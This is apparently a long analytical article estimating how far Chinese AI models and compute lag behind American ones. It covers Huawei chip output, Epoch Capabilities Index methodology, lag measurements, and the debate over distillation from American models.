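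Huawei has responded by building different chips around whatever memory it can get. In Epoch AI's central estimate for 2026, half of Huawei's 1.5 million chips are Ascend 950PRs, which use a slower kind of memory instead of HBM. Another 430,000 are older 910Cs with foreign HBM that Huawei had stockpiled or smuggled. The remaining 320,000 are Ascend 950DTs, which do use HBM. Chinese makers supply it for 240,000 of those, or 16% of all the chips. SemiAnalysis had projected a similar number, according to The Decoder's *Huawei's AI chip production boom reportedly faces a critical shortage*. It expected CXMT to make two million HBM stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs.

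Epoch AI estimates that if Huawei had only Chinese HBM, its output would be about 1% of Nvidia's, making the production ratio about 100 instead of 25. Huawei's stockpile of foreign HBM accounts for much of the difference, and Epoch AI expects the company to use it up in 2026.

### Huawei's chips and Nvidia's

The two versions of the Ascend 950 use the same processor dies but different memory. The table compares them with the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022, and the newer B300.

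| | Ascend 950PR | Ascend 950DT | Nvidia H100 | Nvidia B300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Processing power (H100 = 1) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 3.4 |
| Memory bandwidth, terabytes per second | 1.6 | 4 | 3.3 | 8 |
| Memory, gigabytes | 128 | 144 | 80 | 288 |

The B300 has almost seven times the processing power of either Ascend, but only twice the memory bandwidth of the 950DT. Bandwidth often limits how fast a model can write an answer, because the chip has to read the parameters from memory again for each new token. Training does far more calculation for each piece of data fetched, so it depends more on processing power. Epoch AI assumes the 950DT costs about $20,000 and the B300 $40,000. At those prices, a dollar buys the same bandwidth from either company, but 3.4 times as much processing power from Nvidia.

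In December 2025, McGuire estimated that Nvidia's best chip was five times as powerful as Huawei's best. He also noted that, on Huawei's own roadmap, the 950 would be less powerful than its predecessor, the 910C. He took this as a possible sign that SMIC was struggling to make good chips in quantity, and Epoch AI's account of the smaller dies supports that interpretation.

McGuire's forecasts of chip volume have been less accurate. His central case had Huawei making 400,000 chips in 2025 and a million in 2026, but Epoch AI now estimates 800,000 and 1.5 million. The 2025 estimate matches a scenario he had called very aggressive. His broader conclusion still holds, because even in that scenario Huawei produced only about 5% of Nvidia's compute in 2025 and 4% in 2026. Huawei makes about a quarter as many chips as Nvidia, and each has on average about a seventh of the processing power, so the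 gap in total processing power is roughly 25-fold.

Rated speeds also overstate how Huawei's chips compare with Nvidia's. The 910C is rated at 76% of the H100's speed, but DeepSeek's researchers found that it delivered 60% of the H100's performance.

### Using many weak chips in one training run

Huawei's answer to weaker chips is to connect more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 links 384 Ascend 910Cs across 16 racks, so that they can work almost as one machine. Nvidia's comparable system links 72 chips in one rack. Using the ratings that Blablová and Rahman list, and assuming that the Nvidia rack holds B200s:

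| | CloudMatrix 384 | Nvidia rack of 72 |
|---|---|---|
| Peak speed, 16-bit arithmetic | 2.9 × 10^17 FLOP per second | 1.6 × 10^17 FLOP per second |
| Power for the chips alone | 269 kilowatts | 72 kilowatts |

Huawei's system is 1.8 times as fast but uses over five times as many chips and about twice as much electricity per operation. The extra electricity adds to the cost but is unlikely to stop a Chinese developer, since China, in McGuire's judgment, equals or surpasses the United States in electricity generation.

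Communication between chips is a bigger problem. During training, chips divide up the text, the model or both, and must exchange results before any of them can start the next step. Splitting the same work among more chips requires more exchanges, and each chip may spend more time waiting. In mid-2025, Huawei's custom links had less than half the bandwidth of Nvidia's. Good scheduling can avoid much of this waiting, as DeepSeek showed with the slow links of its H800s, but it takes scarce engineering skill and has to suit the particular chip.

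Clusters with more chips also have more frequent failures. If each chip breaks down on average once every five years, a cluster of 10,000 has a failure about every 4.4 hours. To match 10,000 B300s on paper, a developer would need 67,500 Ascend 950s, and if these were equally reliable, one would fail about every 39 minutes. If each failure stops the whole cluster for 15 minutes while engineers replace the chip and restart from a saved copy, the smaller cluster loses about 6% of its time and the larger one almost 40%. The failure rate and the 15-minute delay are invented, and real operators keep spare chips ready and design systems that recover faster. But McGuire says that Ascend chips are substantially less reliable than Nvidia's, which would widen the difference.

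The gap extends to software. Nvidia has been refining CUDA, the system for programming its chips, since 2007, and the common tools for building AI models work well with it. Huawei introduced its equivalent, CANN, in 2019. Developers quoted by Blablová and Rahman complain of bugs, poor documentation and frequent crashes. Many Chinese teams have therefore used Ascends to run finished models and saved their Nvidia chips for training. Huawei had trained models on its own hardware by mid-2025, but every run it had disclosed used only several thousand chips. According to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, DeepSeek has since been moving its software from CUDA to CANN, which should make the next attempt to train on Ascends easier.

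Despite these problems, a larger number of weak chips can still replace strong ones. The Institute for Progress calculated that Chinese laboratories with enough H200s could match the performance of the best American clusters for about 50% more money. The extra cost would be higher with Ascends, which are weaker than the H200 and lack Nvidia's links and software, and Huawei may not have enough of them. For example, a training run the size of Grok 4's, at 5 × 10^26 FLOP, would occupy 160,000 H100s for 90 days at 40% utilisation. The Ascend 950DT is half as fast, so the same run would need 320,000 of them, which is all that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026.

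China's existing clusters are far smaller than America's largest. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's AI data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world.

### The ratio that matters for a frontier model

The most relevant ratio for frontier training compares how much compute the leading developer on each side can devote to research and training in sufficiently large clusters. The sixteenfold estimate is probably the closest published figure, although its exact definition is uncertain. The production ratio of 25 to 50 better reflects how fast each side can add chips, and it excludes everything that China imports, smuggles or rents. The national ratio of five to seven includes chips used to serve customers and chips in clusters too small for a frontier run.

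A national shortage of compute need not prevent a single large training run. The 160,000 H100s in the Grok 4 example are about 3.5% of the Institute for Progress's estimate of China's total supply. Heim compares compute to factory equipment. A company with fewer production lines can still make a flagship product, but it cannot make as many products or reach as many customers. A laboratory also needs several times the compute of its final run for experiments, so its ability to train a large model depends on how much of the national supply it can get.

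In 2025, Blablová and Rahman described China's supply of AI chips as divided among dozens of developers, with much of it going to inference. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance have large stockpiles of Nvidia chips and are first in line for the best domestic ones, according to The Economist, while DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai have much smaller reserves. Epoch AI calculates that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined.

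Concentrating China's supply in fewer developers would narrow the gap between leading Chinese and US developers more than a moderate increase in the total would. If one Chinese developer had a third of the 4.6 million H100 equivalents, it would have about 1.5 million, close to the 1.7 million that OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. If ten developers shared the supply equally, each would have 460,000, although the national ratio would be the same.

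## How far behind are Chinese models?

In 2026, the best Chinese models were usually about four to eight months behind the best American models on public release. The figure depends on the tests used, the rule for deciding when one model has caught up with another, and whether the comparison covers Chinese models or open-weight ones. The most detailed measurements use the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI's single score for each model.

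### From many benchmarks to one score

Benchmarks become too easy within a year or two, and few models have taken all of them, so a simple average would be misleading. The ECI instead uses item response theory, a method for comparing people who sat different exams. As scaling01 explains, the method describes each benchmark with two numbers. One is its difficulty, the capability at which a model scores 50%. The other is its slope, which measures how sharply scores rise around that point. In its simplest form:

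expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

A program searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce all the known results. The scale is arbitrary, so Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and every other score is relative to those two.

As of 1 September 2026, Epoch AI's scores were 157.3 for Moonshot's Kimi K3, the best Chinese model, and 162.5 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, the overall leader. The table shows the results these scores would predict on two hypothetical benchmarks, both with a slope of 0.2.

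| Difficulty of the benchmark | Kimi K3 | Claude Fable 5 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 81% | 92% | 11 points |
| 165 | 18% | 38% | 20 points |

The same difference in capability looks almost twice as large on the harder test, so a gap in raw test scores is a poor measure of how far behind a model is in time. Stanford University's figure for 2026 is a gap of 2.7 points between the best American and Chinese models. Converting that gap into months requires knowing how fast the leading models' scores rise on the same measure.

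The frontier has risen by about 14 points a year on the ECI since September 2024. Kimi K3 is 5.2 points behind Fable 5, which is about 4.4 months of progress at that rate.

Release dates give another estimate of the lag. K3, released on 16 July 2026, scores between two successive leading models from OpenAI. It is slightly above GPT-5.3 Codex, released on 5 February, and slightly below GPT-5.4 Pro, released on 5 March. The lag is therefore 5.3 months counting from GPT-5.3 Codex, or 4.4 months counting from GPT-5.4 Pro. scaling01 calculated the same range in July from a preliminary score almost two points lower, because that score also fell between these two models.

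Sometimes the two counts differ by much more. DeepSeek's R1 scored between OpenAI's first small reasoning model, o1-mini, and the full o1. It came out 4.3 months after o1-mini and about a month after o1.

The scores are uncertain too. Epoch AI's 90% interval for K3 runs from 154.7 to 159.7. At the bottom of that range, the newest leading American model that K3 matched would be Gemini 3 Pro, then eight months old. At the top, it would be GPT-5.4 Pro, then 4.4 months old.

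### Chinese models and open-weight models

Epoch AI found that Chinese models were seven months behind American ones on average from 2023 to the end of 2025. For each day, it took the best Chinese model available and measured how long it had been since the leading American model was no better, treating scores within one point of each other as equal. The lag ranged from four months to 14, and was longest in May 2024, when a Chinese model first caught up with GPT-4.

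Epoch AI has made similar measurements for open-weight models, and news reports often treat these as measurements of China. The two groups only partly overlap. Meta's models were among the best open-weight ones for years. In July 2023, its Llama 2 70B scored 114 on the ECI, while the best Chinese model scored 102. Some Chinese models are closed. Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus, which customers can use only through an online service, was the highest-scoring Chinese model for a week in spring 2026.

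Epoch AI found that open-weight models were an average of three months behind the frontier from January 2023 to October 2025, less than half the average lag of Chinese models over nearly the same period. Meta's models, which are open-weight but American, explain at least part of the difference.

By 2026 the leading open-weight models were all Chinese, so the lag of open-weight models should be closer to the lag of Chinese models. Epoch AI put the open-weight lag at four months for 1 January to 28 May 2026. It would be six months under a stricter rule for catching up.

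The difference comes from how Epoch AI handles uncertainty. It draws a new set of benchmark results at random from the real ones, so some results appear more than once and others not at all. It then recalculates every model's score and repeats the process many times. An open-weight model counts as having caught up with an older leader if it comes out ahead in at least 5% of these recalculations. Suppose the open model's score is estimated at 151 and the older leader's at 153, and the difference has a standard error of two points. The open model would come out ahead about 16% of the time, so it would count as having caught up even though it is probably weaker.

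The stricter rule, which requires the open model's central estimate to be higher, adds two months to the lag, or a little over two ECI points at a rise of 14 points a year. Six months is the better estimate of the typical lag, and four months is closer to the shortest lag consistent with the data. Epoch AI also found an average gap of eight points over the same period, with a 90% interval of seven to 11. At the same yearly rise, eight points is about seven months, which also supports the longer estimate.

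### Results from other tests

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), measured the lag in one field, cyber-security. In its July 2026 results, two Chinese models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed frontier models released four to seven months before them. For most of 2025, the lag had been six to ten months. AISI used both individual hacking tasks and simulated networks, according to The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*.

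The same two models look weaker on the ECI, where each was more than eight months behind at release under Epoch AI's one-point rule. Either Chinese developers are closer to the frontier in cyber-security than in general ability, or AISI has a more generous standard for similar performance. In December 2025, AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* estimated that open-weight models in general were four to eight months behind, based on other organisations' data.

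The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, has also tested V4-Pro. On ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles, V4-Pro scored 46%, compared with 63% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and 79% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months before V4-Pro, so the lag on these puzzles was longer than that. It is hard to tell how much longer, because CAISI's scores differ from those of the benchmark's organisers, who gave Opus 4.6 about 69%.

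Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, estimated in September 2026 that open-weight models were 4.4 months behind closed ones, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Mozilla used data from METR, a research organisation that rates a model by how long a person would take to do the tasks that the model completes half the time.

Mozilla also calculated that this length doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both rates continued, open models would overtake closed ones in about 11 months. The ECI doesn't support that prediction, since scaling01's trend lines for Chinese and American models never cross. Mozilla campaigns for open models, and its chief technology officer has described the report as partly advocacy. Its estimate of the current lag agrees with Epoch AI's, but the prediction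 based on its growth rates is much less reliable.

The lag has looked both smaller and larger on an index published by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. In July 2026, K3 scored 57 on the index and Fable 5 scored 60. scaling01 calculated that K3 was then only 1.2 to 1.6 months behind, compared with four to five months on the ECI. Tasks for AI agents and short coding problems made up 58% of the index, and K3 is particularly good at coding.

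Artificial Analysis then changed its set of tests. In September, K3 scored 44 and the newer Fable 5.1 scored 53, so the gap had grown from three points to nine without any change to K3. By late November, the leader scored 65 and the best Chinese model scored 47. If the September and November scores are comparable, the gap had doubled in about two months, and the best Chinese model had still not matched Fable 5.1.

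### Practice on public tests

Developers can train on the questions in a public benchmark, or on similar ones. Epoch AI points to evidence that open-weight models do worse than closed ones on private benchmarks, and suggests that open-weight developers may put more effort into raising public scores. If this kind of training raised a Chinese model's ECI by three points more than an American one's, the lag would look about two and a half months shorter than it is.

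K3 shows how much the choice of tests can matter. Moonshot published results on 35 benchmarks, and K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. But 24 of the 35 tested vision or work as an agent, and none tested very long documents or advanced mathematics. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems that Epoch AI keeps mostly secret, preliminary results put K3 behind GPT-5.2 Pro, which was already seven months old.

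Private tests can also be unfair to Chinese models. A tester who wants to keep the questions secret may avoid the developer's own servers and run the model through another company. If that company has set the model up badly, the score will be too low.

### Computing time per question

GPT-5.5 has an ECI of 158.7, and GPT-5.5 Pro, which works longer on each answer, has 161.7. The difference equals about two and a half months of frontier progress.

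Many of the leading scores since mid-2025 belong to these expensive Pro versions. Without them, K3 would have been 2.8 to 4.4 months behind at release instead of 4.4 to 5.3. The ordinary versions are the better comparison for a company choosing a model for everyday work, but the Pro versions matter more to a government worried about the most dangerous thing a model can do.

scaling01 argues that the Chinese model K3 needs more reasoning than American models to reach the same answer, and the ECI does not account for this. A country short of chips can run fewer copies of such a model than of one that needs less reasoning, even if their test scores are equal.

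### Models that developers have not released

All of these lags depend on release dates, but a developer may have a working model for months before the public can use it. If American developers wait longer than Chinese ones, the measured lag is too short:

lag between finished models = measured lag + American delay − Chinese delay

Anthropic's Mythos Preview is the best-documented case of a delay between internal access and public release. Anthropic's employees had access to it from 24 February 2026, although this may not have been the final version. Anthropic announced it on 7 April, and on 9 June released Fable 5, which scaling01 thinks is probably a smaller model distilled from Mythos Preview. The public therefore got a model of about the same strength three and a half months after Anthropic's employees did.

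Even so, Mythos hardly affects the estimate for K3. GPT-5.4 Pro had already passed K3's level on 5 March, and counting Mythos from 24 February moves that date back by only nine days. But OpenAI must also have had GPT-5.4 Pro for some time before releasing it, and outsiders don't know how long. scaling01 suggests more thorough safety testing in the United States could add about a month to the lag.

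The delays vary. In July 2026, scaling01 suspected that OpenAI and Anthropic had finished GPT-6 and Fable 5.1 but were holding them back, which made K3 look closer to the frontier. By mid-September, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 held the top two places on a public coding leaderboard.

### How long until a Chinese model matches today's leader?

The lags so far look backwards. They give the time since the frontier was where the best Chinese model is now. A forecast of when China will match today's best American model can give a very different number. With a gap of G points, and scores that rise steadily:

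backward-looking lag = G / yearly rise of the leader's score

forward-looking lag = G / yearly rise of the follower's score

The backward-looking lag and the wait to match the current leader are equal only if both sides improve at the same speed. A new American model also affects them differently. When GPT-6 Astra came out, K3's backward-looking lag did not change, because the frontier had passed K3's level in March, but China's wait to match the new leader began with the release.

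scaling01's trend line for Chinese models reaches the estimated score of Mythos Preview in March 2027, 11 months after Anthropic announced it, with a range of about nine to 14 months. Using only Moonshot's or Z.ai's models, which have improved faster, the forecast is just under nine months.

As a check on such forecasts, the table uses Epoch AI's scores from September 2026 to show how long it took for a Chinese model to overtake each of several leading American models.

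| American leader | Release | First Chinese model with a higher ECI | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | December 2024 | Qwen3-235B Thinking | 7.2 months |
| o3 | April 2025 | Kimi K2.5 | 9.4 months |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | GLM-5.1 | 8.0 months |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | Qwen3.7-Max | 6.0 months |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | Kimi K3 | 7.1 months |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | February 2026 | Kimi K3 | 5.3 months |
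| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 2026 | none by 1 September | over 5.9 months |

The first six waits average about seven months. They seem to get shorter towards the bottom of the table, but the last row is a reason not to conclude much from that, because a recent leader can have a short wait only if a Chinese model has already overtaken it.

### Is the lag shrinking?

The gap shrank from 14 months in May 2024 to about four when R1 came out in January 2025, and has shown no clear trend since. The table applies Epoch AI's one-point rule to its September 2026 scores for every day since the start of 2025, using both ways of counting.

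| Average lag of the best Chinese model | 2025 | January to August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Since the last American leader it matched | 6.3 months | 7.3 months |
| Since the first American leader it did not match | 4.1 months | 6.0 months |

Both counts were higher in 2026, but an error of two points in a model's score shifts the lag by almost two months, so the rise could easily be noise. The lag also swung widely during 2026. By the first count, it passed nine and a half months in late March and fell to just over five when K3 came out in July. Each new Chinese model cuts the lag, which then grows by a day every day until the next one. Headlines after a Chinese release therefore tend to report an unusually small lag.

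AISI's cyber results show the gap narrowing from 6–10 months to 4–7 months, but they cover only one field. The Artificial Analysis scores from November suggest the gap is widening. Tom's Hardware warned in a headline on 27 November 2026 that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind, but this is a forecast.

For publicly released models in 2026, a reasonable estimate of the lag is four to eight months, with a central estimate of about six. The lag is probably longer on private tests and in advanced mathematics, and shorter in coding. It may be a month or more longer between models that developers have finished but not released. Even eight months is much shorter than the roughly 13 months that a 16-fold gap in training compute alone would suggest.

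## Why are Chinese models closer than their hardware suggests?

The best-known explanation is distillation, in which Chinese developers train their models on the answers of American models. The Institute for Progress (IFP) has tried to measure the effect. As ChinaTalk describes the estimate, the leading American laboratories have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese laboratories rent abroad. Based on how capabilities have grown with compute in the past, that should put the Chinese laboratories about 13 months behind, but IFP calculates that distillation recovers about 6.5 of those months. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* likens this to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips.

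### Checking the estimate

The lag formula gives the same numbers. If effective compute grows 13-fold a year, a 16-fold gap produces a lag of 13 months and a fourfold gap a lag of 6.5. This agreement doesn't confirm much, because any estimate that starts from a 16-fold gap and similar growth rates will give about 13 months. The comparison with four times as many chips follows from the claim that distillation halves the lag. Because the lag is proportional to the logarithm of the gap, halving it is equivalent to shrinking the gap to its square root, in this case from 16-fold to fourfold. The halving claim is all that the estimate adds about distillation, and IFP based it on a small amount of evidence, including DeepSeek's experiments with R1.

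The table applies the formula in reverse, giving the compute gap that would produce each of several possible lags, again assuming that effective compute grows 13-fold a year. Dividing 16 by that gap gives the boost that a Chinese developer must be getting from something other than its own chips.

| Actual lag | Compute gap that would produce it | Boost needed to explain the difference |
|---|---|---|
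| 4 months | 2.4x | 6.8x |
| 6 months | 3.6x | 4.4x |
| 8 months | 5.5x | 2.9x |
| 10 months | 8.5x | 1.9x |

With a six-month lag, the boost would be about sevenfold if effective compute grew fivefold a year, and about threefold if it grew 30-fold. Estimates may also understate the lag, which would explain some of the puzzle. The ChinaTalk article adds two months because American companies wait longer to release finished models, and an eight-month lag would require a boost of only about threefold. If Chinese developers also train their models more heavily for public tests, the required boost would be even smaller.

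Other estimates of what distillation is worth are similar. An August 2026 report from IFP starts from a tenfold compute gap and an eight-month American lead, and cites an unnamed US industry estimate that stopping distillation could add about seven months. That makes 15 months in total, whereas the formula gives 11 for a tenfold gap and would give 15 only if effective compute grew just sixfold or so a year. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft in Washington, cited in Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*, thinks that a gap of three to six months could almost double without distillation. All these figures are calculations or judgements, because nobody has yet observed what Chinese developers would achieve without American models to learn from.

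Chinese labs also benefit from the United States in ways other than distillation. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) lists smuggled chips, purchased training tasks, espionage and researchers who return home. ChinaTalk calls the whole effect "drafting", as when a cyclist saves energy by riding behind another, and suspects that it is worth somewhat more than 6.5 months.

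Epoch AI considers three ways a developer short of compute could keep up: inventing better methods, copying other developers' methods, or learning from the outputs of stronger models. Each narrows the gap only if it helps the follower more than the leader.

### Inventing better methods

Chinese developers have good reason to save compute because they are short of it. In testimony to a US House committee, Kyle Chan attributes the shortage to limited capital as well as export controls. He describes efficient architectures and quantisation (storing a model's numbers with fewer digits) as responses to it.

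One of the best-known results is DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention. When a language model generates text, it stores some numbers for each earlier token to avoid reprocessing the whole text. In a long conversation, these numbers can fill much of a chip's memory. DeepSeek's method compresses them, so the same chip can handle longer texts or more users.

Small developers may also take more risks. Testing an unusual architecture in a full training run costs far less if the run is small, while a leader with a much larger run may prefer proven methods. But leaders can run many more experiments before committing to a full run, and most of the field's most influential methods have come from them. Epoch AI points out that OpenAI and Google developed modern transformer-based language models, scaling laws and reasoning models.

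DeepSeek also publishes its methods, so American developers can use them. Once they do, the original lag returns.

Chinese talent, which some people credit for the six-month lag, could account for it only if Chinese developers were several times as efficient as their American rivals, and there is little evidence that they are. The formula's 13 months already assumes that both sides have equally good methods, and able researchers explain how Chinese developers can meet that assumption. More than half of the world's top AI researchers are of Chinese origin, according to Hindustan Times, which counts those who present papers at the field's main conference. But that figure includes people who work in the United States, and Epoch AI notes that most Chinese researchers who go to American institutions stay there.

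### Copying methods

A developer can learn about a rival's methods from papers, gossip or new employees. Even just learning that something works helps developers decide where to spend their effort. Epoch AI's example is AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's protein model. A small academic team that knew only the outline of its design built a similar model, RoseTTAFold, within about seven months. RoseTTAFold used roughly half as much training compute, but scored 80 on a standard measure of accuracy, compared with 90 for AlphaFold 2.

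Reasoning models spread even faster. Several developers released their own within months of OpenAI's o1, some using several times less training compute. Epoch AI has heard, only by word of mouth, that Anthropic reproduced the method within two weeks of the announcement.

SemiAnalysis describes a repeated cycle in which one laboratory makes an advance and the others work out how it did so and catch up. It finds that open models have matched the first closed model of each generation in half the time it took in the previous one. This suggests that advances are spreading faster, but it doesn't show that followers are getting closer to the frontier, because the leader has usually improved its own model in the meantime. Chinese models' lag behind the frontier has shown no clear downward trend since early 2025.

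Copying explains less of the puzzle than these examples suggest, because the formula already assumes that the follower gets every new method at the same time as the leader. Even perfect copying would therefore leave the follower 13 months behind, and slow or incomplete copying would make the lag longer.

However, the follower can use a smaller share of its compute for research. If it has a sixteenth of the leader's total compute but uses 20% of it for final training runs, while the leader uses 10%, the gap in compute for final runs is only eightfold. The expected lag then falls from 13 months to just under ten. Of the two Chinese developers with published spending, only MiniMax clearly does this.

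Waiting also makes some training material cheaper. Leading developers pay outside suppliers for new datasets and reinforcement-learning environments, which are sets of tasks with a program that scores each attempt. ChinaTalk reports that suppliers often sell the same material more widely some months later, at a much lower price. The leader can't wait for that price without giving up its lead. Nobody has published a good estimate of how much Chinese developers save, so it is hard to say how many months this takes off their lag.

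### Learning from a stronger model

In the original form of distillation, a student model sees the probability that its teacher gives to every possible next token. It can learn that one word is right, another is almost as good and a third makes no sense. Nathan Lambert, who works on the open model Olmo 3, explains in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that companies selling access to their models don't reveal enough for this. An outside developer can collect only text. In the current dispute, "distillation" has the looser meaning of training on this text, which is how Toner (2026) uses it in testimony to the US Senate.

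Training only on a stronger model's text can still spare a weaker model a lot of reinforcement learning. Suppose the weaker model solves a certain kind of problem once in 1,000 attempts and writes 10,000 tokens each time. It has to generate about 10 million tokens to find one correct solution, while the stronger model, if it succeeds half the time, needs about 20,000. By training on the stronger model's solution, the weaker one avoids nearly all of this search.

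Training on a teacher's solutions also makes the follower's own reinforcement learning work better. DeepSeek's method for R1 samples 16 answers to each question, and the model learns nothing from a question if all 16 are wrong. At a success rate of one in 1,000, at least one answer is right on only 1.6% of questions. If the teacher's solutions raise the success rate to 10%, that share rises to 81%, so the model can learn from about 50 times as many questions.

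A developer can also use distillation to target its own model's weaknesses. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, points out that the prompts a developer chooses determine which skills the new model acquires.

Of the three methods, this one most clearly favours the follower, because the leader has no stronger rival to learn from. It has probably also become more useful, because a teacher model's answers can shorten the stages of training that use reinforcement learning and related techniques. Hindustan Times reports that American companies now spend more than half of their compute on these stages, up from a twentieth in early 2024.

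### DeepSeek's experiments with R1

DeepSeek tested distillation by fine-tuning smaller models, including several from Alibaba's Qwen family, on about 800,000 examples produced by its own R1 model. Epoch AI estimates that these examples total about 4 billion tokens. Training a 32-billion-parameter model on that text once takes about 8 × 10^20 FLOP, roughly 1/4,000 of the compute used to pre-train DeepSeek-V3.

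DeepSeek also trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model directly with reinforcement learning for more than 10,000 steps. The result, from the R1 paper, is in the last row of the table.

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (the teacher) | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled Qwen, 32 billion parameters | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen, 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
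| Distilled Qwen, 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen, 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |
| Qwen, 32 billion, reinforcement learning only | 47.0% | 91.6% | 55.0% |

The distilled model scored 26 points higher on AIME and seven points higher on GPQA Diamond than the model that had learned by trial and error. It benefited from all the compute DeepSeek had already put into R1, which is the advantage a follower hopes to get from someone else's model.

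How much compute distillation saves depends on the test. Epoch AI calculates that it cut the pre-training compute needed for a given score severalfold on GPQA Diamond, and by a factor of hundreds or more on MATH. The MATH figure is weak evidence of general ability, because even the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 84% on MATH but was far behind the others on the harder tests.

Evidence from a wider range of tasks suggests that distillation saves less. Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size on several tests while training on a sixth as many tokens, but distillation was only one part of its training recipe. OpenAI's smaller "mini" models are probably distilled from its larger ones, and people comparing answers preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only 56% of the time. The mini models do noticeably worse on questions that require a lot of factual knowledge, as expected if a model's size limits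 how much it can store.

Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation makes a follower's compute go several times further, but probably not ten times. IFP's fourfold figure is therefore plausible, but so are figures well above and below it. If effective compute grows 13-fold a year, a twofold saving equals about three months of growth and a sixfold saving about eight.

DeepSeek's experiment was also easier than distilling a rival's model. DeepSeek owned the teacher and could use all of its written reasoning, which American companies normally hide from customers. The students were smaller than the teacher and only had to approach its level. A Chinese developer trying to match the best American models needs to pre-train a large model of its own. IFP's August report notes that a student gains less the smaller it is relative to its teacher, so a shortage of chips also limits what a developer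 can get from distillation.

### How much data Chinese companies collected

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It attributed over 13 million of them to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. According to Hindustan Times, Anthropic reported in September that five Chinese companies had collected over 180 million messages in five months. 80,000 Hours reports that Anthropic attributed 151 million messages over three months to Alibaba alone.

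Lambert guesses that each exchange in the February report contained 10,000 to 25,000 tokens. At that length, MiniMax and Moonshot together would have obtained 150 to 400 billion tokens. Olmo 3's developers used 20 billion for the corresponding stage of training, so Lambert thinks this much data could make a real difference to a model. He considers DeepSeek's share negligible. If the messages in the September report were equally long, they contained 1.8 to 4.5 trillion tokens, between an eighth and a third of the amount of text DeepSeek used to pre-train V3. Many of them may have been much shorter, and nobody outside the companies knows how many ended up in training data.

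Anthropic has a commercial interest in these allegations because the companies it accuses sell cheaper competing models. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* also reports that Anthropic wants Congress to make industrial-scale distillation illegal. In a policy paper, Anthropic credits Chinese laboratories with world-class talent but says they have stayed close through large-scale distillation and loopholes in export controls. Tom's Hardware reports that several leading Chinese laboratories deny that their progress came from distillation.

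Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company filings and government documents and found that using American models to generate training data had spread from research into ordinary industrial practice (The Straits Times, *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*). Much of that work involves small specialised models, so the review shows that the practice is common, but not how much it helps the best Chinese models.

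*How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* (Fedasiuk, 2026) reports that the White House has accused Moonshot of building a system to copy Anthropic's Fable model. But Fable 5 had been public for only five weeks when Moonshot announced Kimi K3. Unless Moonshot had earlier access, Fable's answers could have influenced only the last part of K3's training.

Some Chinese models have also introduced themselves as Claude or ChatGPT. The America First Policy Institute's *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* treats this as a sign that DeepSeek's training data contained a lot of OpenAI's output, and that distillation was critical to its success. Such introductions are weak evidence, since a model can pick up the same phrases from web pages where people have posted ChatGPT's answers. Epoch AI mentions similar suspicions that Anthropic has trained on DeepSeek's outputs.

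Chinese models come closest to American ones in coding. MiniMax's requests concentrated on coding by AI agents, and ChinaTalk reports that Alibaba's concentrated on software engineering and long tasks. The overlap fits the view that distillation helps a lot, but the developers' own reinforcement learning could also explain it, since that works well on programs, which are easy to check automatically.

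Much of the public argument is about whether distillation is legitimate, which doesn't affect how useful a model's outputs are as training data. Fudan University's *America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) calls distillation a widely accepted industry technique, and Chinese officials have told their American counterparts much the same. Fedasiuk agrees that every AI laboratory uses it, and wants the US government to punish only large-scale fraud. American companies consider collecting their outputs a breach of contract.

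Interconnected, whose author visited most of China's leading laboratories, objected in the spring that commentators had blamed the whole country although Anthropic had accused three companies. That objection is weaker now that Anthropic has also accused Alibaba, Z.ai and Xiaomi.

### Why distilled data is not enough

Lambert doubts that distillation is crucial to what Chinese laboratories achieve in post-training, or that anyone can easily estimate how many months of progress it gives them. His main reason is that the best models now depend on large-scale reinforcement learning, which each developer has to do for itself. A model learns partly from its own mistakes, which another model's answers don't contain. Generating the model's own attempts takes most of the compute in this training, and a developer can't replace them with text it has bought or collected from a rival.

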